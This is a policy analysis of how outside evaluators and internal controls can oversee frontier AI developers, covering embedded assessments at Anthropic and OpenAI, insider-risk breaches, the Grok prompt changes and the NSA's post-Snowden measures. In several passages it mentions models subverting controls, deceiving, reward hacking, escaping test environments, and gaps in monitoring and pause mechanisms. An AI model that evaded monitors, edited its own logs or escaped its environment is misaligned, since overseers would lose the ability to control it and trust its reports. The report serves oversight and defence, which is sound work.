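Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three levels at which auditors could work. At the model level, they would check whether tests of dangerous capabilities are sound and whether filters block what they should. These audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logs and monitoring, stay valid longer, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills. Audits of governance, which examine who can approve a release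 or override a safety decision, cost the least and stay valid the longest.

For internal use, the systems around the model look like the best place for an auditor to start. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations for almost a year. An auditor could have noticed this without understanding biology, by comparing a list of the places where staff and contractors used the model with a list of the places where the filters were running.

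Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed audit team, with a chief audit executive on the company's staff and outside specialists for some of the work. Employees could handle the most sensitive information, and the outsiders would add credibility. How often to audit would depend on the subject. Developers were releasing a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would have to cover about three releases at once.

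Internal auditors know the developer well and can see things that the company would never show a competitor's former employee. But they normally report to the board, not to the public. If the board wants to beat competitors as much as the managers do, it may ignore the auditors' warnings.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has access close to that of an employee. METR made the first attempt in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's agent monitoring. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents,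 which were often unreliable. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has widened its coverage.

By then, both companies had promised more. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
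| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with an agreed scope for each assessor |
| People and time | Six staff, under a pledge of ongoing access | Apollo Research: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to the agreed scope |
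| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Ending | No law requires Anthropic to continue | No law requires OpenAI to continue or renew |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's staff have a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has experience of dealing with an escaped agent.

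OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Apollo's team is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

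Transluce has a narrower job. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score. The review should show whether the tests are any good, but Transluce could approve them all without learning what OpenAI's agents do day to day.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator.

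### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they start. Their recommendations are a useful standard for judging current arrangements.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents; agents' permissions and security; alignment | At least all three |
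| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
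| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

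METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to this. OpenAI's published scopes touch on all three subjects in the first row, but they cover fixed periods of six weeks or four months. A developer that knows when its evaluators will leave can postpone awkward work until then. Even if it doesn't, a new model might arrive the week after they leave.

The second row depends on who decides what is relevant. Under GovAI's proposal, evaluators would get anything they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. If the developer alone decides, evaluators may never learn what to ask for. The government inspector who visited Theranos in 2013 saw a laboratory full of commercial equipment but not the room where the company kept its own devices.

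The last row is the weakest part of the plan. For now, a serious warning would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, both part of the company's own governance. Charnock and colleagues would involve a government body only as the practice matures, and only for serious problems that other mechanisms have failed to fix. That order makes sense for a badly configured monitor, but less so for a model that might already be tampering with the next one, because the model could finish before the company decides what to do.

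### Secrets and redactions

Developers have reason to worry about letting outsiders in. Evaluators may overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and staff may casually tell them things they would never put in writing. Evaluators can also be hacked. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, although METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

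Working on site reduces some of this risk, because evaluators can use the company's computers and leave the data where it is. A contract can also make them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that, with strict enough terms, an evaluator could in some ways be a smaller risk to trade secrets than an employee who can move straight to a rival.

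Redactions are harder to settle by contract, since only the company and the evaluator know what is missing. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and examined each of its five redactions. It judged that disclosing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The redactions to METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed mattered much more, since they covered most of the study's best evidence. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to take METR's word.

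Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra thinks outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence, rather than verdicts, and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and independent scientists could draw their own conclusions. Publishing the evidence would also expose bad evaluators, because readers can't tell from a favourable verdict alone whether an investigation was thorough or just friendly to the company.

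By that standard, a right to "narrow" redactions is too vague. Anthropic's redactions in November may all have been justified, but they were hardly narrow in effect. A better contract would let a third party with no stake in the company, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, settle disputes over what to redact.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

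Despite these ties, METR's published work does not read as lenient towards Anthropic. METR told the public that Anthropic had removed key evidence, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator can still be too gentle in ways that outsiders never see, for example by not asking an awkward question.

The whole field is short of independent experts. Among those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report on California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third works at the state office that receives the companies' confidential summaries. These moves are not improper, and the state needs people who understand frontier models. But the people working at a regulator, an evaluator and a developer may be former colleagues who hope to work together again.

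Some evaluators also have financial ties to AI developers. METR has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture meets that standard less clearly, because it is also a business partner that helps clients adopt Claude. Apollo Research has a monitoring product that AI developers might want to buy. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI has let in an assessor partly owned by a competitor. Goodfire has little reason to flatter OpenAI, but readers of its findings should know about the connection. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

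Gyges is right that six people cannot follow everything that thousands of agents do at Anthropic. They have to choose what to examine and rely on the company's tools to find it. When METR's team moved in, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made the related point that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

The essay goes too far when it suggests that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because Amodei has since proposed a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. But until such a law exists, the essay's complaint about authority remains valid.

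### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

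The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share information that company policy forbids them to share. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and the policies, which aren't public.

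Whoever is right, the case may make evaluators' work harder. Staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved METR may answer an evaluator's questions cautiously or avoid the evaluator altogether. Evaluators would then lose one of the main advantages of working on site, the chance to hear worries that employees have not raised with management. The whistleblower protections in California's new law offer little help because they do not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

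OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. A clear rule would let staff answer any question within the agreed scope without asking a manager first, and would make evaluators, not employees, responsible for keeping the answers secure.

### If a company withdraws access

A company may want its evaluators gone because they have found something embarrassing, or because it has legal worries. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on what had gone wrong, and a court could also order a developer to hand over an evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues warn that when assessments are voluntary, companies that take part face such risks while those that refuse avoid them.

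One suggestion for persuading hesitant developers to take part is an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. This might get a company to start, but it would have the most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst. The public might then mistake the evaluators' presence for approval, and so be worse informed than if they had never come.

If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would keep what its staff had already learned, but that knowledge would quickly become outdated as new models arrived. A contract could reduce the harm by requiring the company to give notice and explain its decision publicly, and by letting evaluators publish their existing findings after they leave. A company could also write embedded evaluators into the safety framework that California requires it to follow, so that it could not remove them without a public justification.

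A legal right of access would be stronger, but the nuclear safety board has one and the Energy Department still refused eight of its requests in six months. The right needs a consequence that takes effect without a long argument. A law could, for instance, bar a developer from using unreleased models for AI research from the time it shuts its evaluators out until it lets them back in. Stalling would then lose the developer research time, not just some goodwill as it does now. No American law goes that far yet, but developers will not be able simply to cancel the outside audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

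## How can a developer limit misuse by its own staff and agents?

Outside evaluators cannot watch every employee and agent, so preventing misuse day to day is mostly the developer's job. Security specialists call the problem insider risk, which covers people or agents who misuse access the company gave them and outsiders who steal that access.

### Five kinds of insider

Employees have the widest access and know the systems best. An employee might sell secrets, or might switch off a safeguard to meet a deadline. Contractors often do a developer's work on another firm's computers, under managers the developer did not choose. Developers easily overlook contractors, as Anthropic did when it left their conversations without bioweapon filters for eleven months.

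An outsider who steals a password appears in the records under the owner's name, so the company may notice nothing unusual until the thief does something the owner never would. Agents use credentials the company gave them, and they can do a lot of damage overnight without anyone intending it.

Executives are a fifth kind. They can order the controls lifted, and the people who run the controls work for them.

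### The Mythos Preview breach

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, and the group reportedly got in through that person's access (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg first reported the access on 21 April. Its source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration.

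In a statement quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor or affected its own core systems.

Anthropic was withholding the model from the public, but the group gained access through a supplier. Nobody has reported any harm from the breach, but if the group could still demonstrate the model to reporters, its access had probably lasted for most of two weeks. It is unclear from the statement whether Anthropic had noticed the breach before Bloomberg asked about it.

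The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the April breach as perhaps the most significant of several security lapses at Anthropic that spring. In March a badly configured publishing system had revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its coding agent. The essay rates frontier developers at about level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, which means they can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not the best-equipped governments. The April breach suggests that some contractors' systems are below level 3.

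Flaws in a company's software can also let outsiders in. *AI thinks different* (Birchler, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the 18,000 or more security issues that Anthropic fixed in its own systems "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry". Birchler, a technology writer, has seen higher numbers from other companies that searched their software with Mythos. The count is a poor measure of danger, because a company that never looked would have no issues to report, and because thousands of the issues may have been trivial while a single one could have exposed a model's weights.

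### The changes to Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. Grok then began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke its policies. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," it wrote in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat.

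xAI promised extra checks on employees' changes and began publishing Grok's prompts so that anyone could review them. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. A second such change within three months suggests that it had not fixed the weakness after the first.

Because Grok was a public product, its users quickly saw that something was wrong. If somebody altered the instructions of an internal agent that prepares training data, there would be no customers to report the problem.

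### Deciding who gets in

Under access by need, people can use only the models and data their current work requires. This limits the harm that a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password can do. But it slows research, because scientists often get ideas from projects other than their own, and they must request access and wait each time they need something new.

A developer can require separate approval to use model versions without safeguards, which biosecurity testers need but most programmers do not. The approval could name the people, the project and an end date. Most of the burden would fall on safety researchers, who use these versions the most, and a slow process could delay the tests that the rest of the company relies on. Approving a whole project at once would burden them less than approving each experiment.

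*Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies hold other risky models. Some are "model organisms", which researchers train to cheat or deceive in order to study the behaviour. A small variant of a public model might never go through a safety evaluation. The essay recommends a full inventory of internal models and an automatic process for deciding which need closer study. It also calls for stronger security for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one, which would make the rules for some internal use stricter than those for release.

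Vetting means checking people's backgrounds before giving them sensitive access. It can reveal a record of theft or an undisclosed tie to a competitor. But it slows hiring, intrudes on private lives and may exclude good researchers because of where they come from. A check at hiring can't show what somebody will do five years later. Contractors need vetting too, and a developer has to require it in the contract or trust the supplier to do it.

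### Second approvals and permanent records

Two-person authorisation requires staff to get a colleague's approval for certain actions, such as copying a model's weights or turning off a monitor, so one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough to carry them out. This causes delays, especially at night and during emergencies. If staff need approval for hundreds of routine changes, they will probably start approving one another's requests without reading them, so the rule works best for a short list of dangerous actions.

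Logs record who did what. They are useful evidence only if the people they describe cannot alter them, so a separate team should hold the logs, or at least a copy. Logs may deter staff who know about them and can help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they don't prevent misuse directly. They also reduce researchers' privacy, and researchers may hesitate to ask a model an awkward question if their manager can read it. A company can limit this problem by letting only the security team read individual records, and by logging each time the team does so.

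A developer also has to read its logs. According to Anthropic, the earliest of the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 dated to April, but it began reviewing its test transcripts only on 23 July, so the evidence had been in its records for up to three months. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the review began.

### Limits on agents

The models in those tests ran without classifiers or monitoring but still had their usual safety training. Anthropic later explained that a mistake in an outside company's test environment had let them reach the internet. Safety training therefore doesn't replace limits on what an agent can access.

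A developer can give each agent its own identity instead of letting it use an engineer's. The logs then show whether the agent or the engineer acted, and the agent can have narrower permissions than the person who started it. Anthropic's decision not to let Mythos Preview manage access controls is a sensible minimum. An agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own logs, change the monitor that watches it, or approve its own work on a successor model's training code.

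OpenAI and Anthropic have both added faster responses to worrying model activity since the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools alert its security teams within 30 minutes of detecting such activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system scans actions as the model works, blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit the test environment, and ends the task. Anthropic also now blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

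Half an hour is quick for a person, but an agent that takes ten actions a minute could take 300 before the pause. Blocking an action immediately avoids that problem, but every false alarm then stops legitimate work. A false alarm at 2 a.m. could end an overnight experiment, for example, and the researcher might not find out until morning.

### Protected reporting

An employee who sees a colleague, an agent or a manager misuse a model needs a safe way to report it. A reporting channel can catch misuse that looks normal in the logs, because a colleague may know that the stated reason for some work is false. Some reports will stem from honest mistakes or grudges, and investigating them takes time. A channel is also useless if reports go back to the manager they accuse. California's new whistleblower protections cover only some employees, but a company could promise the same protections to all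 its staff and to contractors, who work where Anthropic's controls failed in April.

### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried many of these controls after a contractor, Edward Snowden, took classified files and gave them to journalists. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013 the NSA began drawing up a list of 40 measures against insider threats.

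Two years later the agency told Congress's intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them, and Congress asked for an audit. For the audit, the inspector general chose seven measures that mattered most for controlling people with privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. A redacted version of the August 2016 report became public the following year, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes.

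| Measure | What the 2016 audit found |
| --- | --- |
| Tiers of access for system administrators | Effective |
| A count of administrators | Effective |
| Two-person access to server rooms | Partly in place; unlocked equipment at three or more of the four sites visited |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly in place; some high-risk users left out |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not fully in place |
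| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved; the number kept rising |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable drives | Not achieved; the number kept rising |

The NSA had trouble reducing privileged access partly because it did not know how many people had it. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. They withdrew access from some users, made them reapply, and reported the resulting number as a reduction before approving more people. In some cases officials declared a measure complete before writing the internal report on it.

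The inspector general blamed the lack of a strategy. The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently after the leaks, and called its progress "a good news story". An agency that has just lost its secrets can't spend a year planning, but the urgency doesn't explain why the NSA reported unfinished work as finished.

Some of the gaps lasted for years. Two-person access was still not in place in 2018, according to Techdirt's *Inspector General Says NSA Still Hasn't Implemented Its Post-Snowden Internal Security Measures*. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) again listed it as not properly implemented for data centres and equipment rooms. The same report found that 11 systems had apparently failed to send records to the agency's central auditing system in the spring of 2021. One had sent nothing for about 18 months, and roughly six months of its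 records were permanently lost.

The NSA also made progress in the 2021 fiscal year, when it consistently applied its policies in six of eight areas of computer security, up from one the year before. No area reached the next level, which requires an agency to measure how well its controls work.

The NSA had advantages that no AI company has. It could require government security clearances, although Snowden had one. Leakers faced prison, and the agency's inspectors could enter secret facilities. If the NSA needed most of a decade to carry out part of its plan, a company that announces similar controls probably hasn't finished putting them in place either.

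An AI developer's task is easier than the NSA's in one respect, because the NSA had to protect millions of documents that analysts needed to share, while a model's weights are a few very large files that hardly anyone needs to copy. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, which makes moving such files out slower and easier to detect. The limit would hardly affect staff who only use the model.

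### Which controls do customers already face?

| Control inside the company | Counterpart for customers |
| --- | --- |
| Access by need | Tiers of access, such as OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders |
| Approval for safeguard-free versions | Partial: filters block most customers, and vetted ones face fewer blocks |
| Vetting | Checks for those special tiers, but usually not for ordinary customers |
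| Logs that users cannot alter | The developer keeps records of customers' use |
| Limits on agents | Partial: products have monitoring, but customers' agents cannot touch the developer's training code |
| Two-person authorisation | None |
| Protected reporting | None |
| Limits on executives | None |

Release rules mostly protect the public from a model's answers and from customers who would misuse the model. They are written for developers that want their safeguards to work. The internal controls that have no counterpart in release rules deal with insiders who don't want the safeguards to work, so extending customers' safeguards to staff would leave those cases uncovered. For example, a filter on Grok's answers might have caught the bad ones, but it would not have stopped an employee from changing the prompt.

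### When the order comes from the top

In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions again, this time on purpose. The new prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and users accused the company of tilting it to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The review that somebody bypassed in May would not have stopped this change, because its purpose is to make sure that the company approves of changes.

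A company is entitled to decide how its chatbot talks about the news, but that freedom is more worrying if an executive orders engineers to remove the monitors from an internal model or train it to favour the company's owner. Most controls assume that the person under suspicion reports to an honest manager, which isn't true of someone at the top of the company.

Two-person authorisation can still help if the second person does not answer to the chief executive. For a few actions, such as turning off monitoring or using a safeguard-free version outside testing, the company could require consent from an independent board member. This would slow the company's response in an emergency, though the board could name a deputy who is always available. The rule would add little protection at a company whose chief executive also controls the board.

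An outside party could keep a copy of the most important logs, so that no executive could have them deleted. If a company has embedded evaluators, they could do this. Publishing a model's instructions, as xAI promised to do after the May incident, also reveals changes but doesn't prevent them. A company would be reluctant to publish its internal agents' instructions, but it could file them with an auditor each time they change.

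Today, an executive who wants a secretly altered model needs help from engineers, any of whom could refuse or report it. As agents take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about such a change. A developer can preserve some of that protection by making its agents keep to their limits no matter who gives the order, and by requiring several people from different parts of the company to approve any change to those limits.
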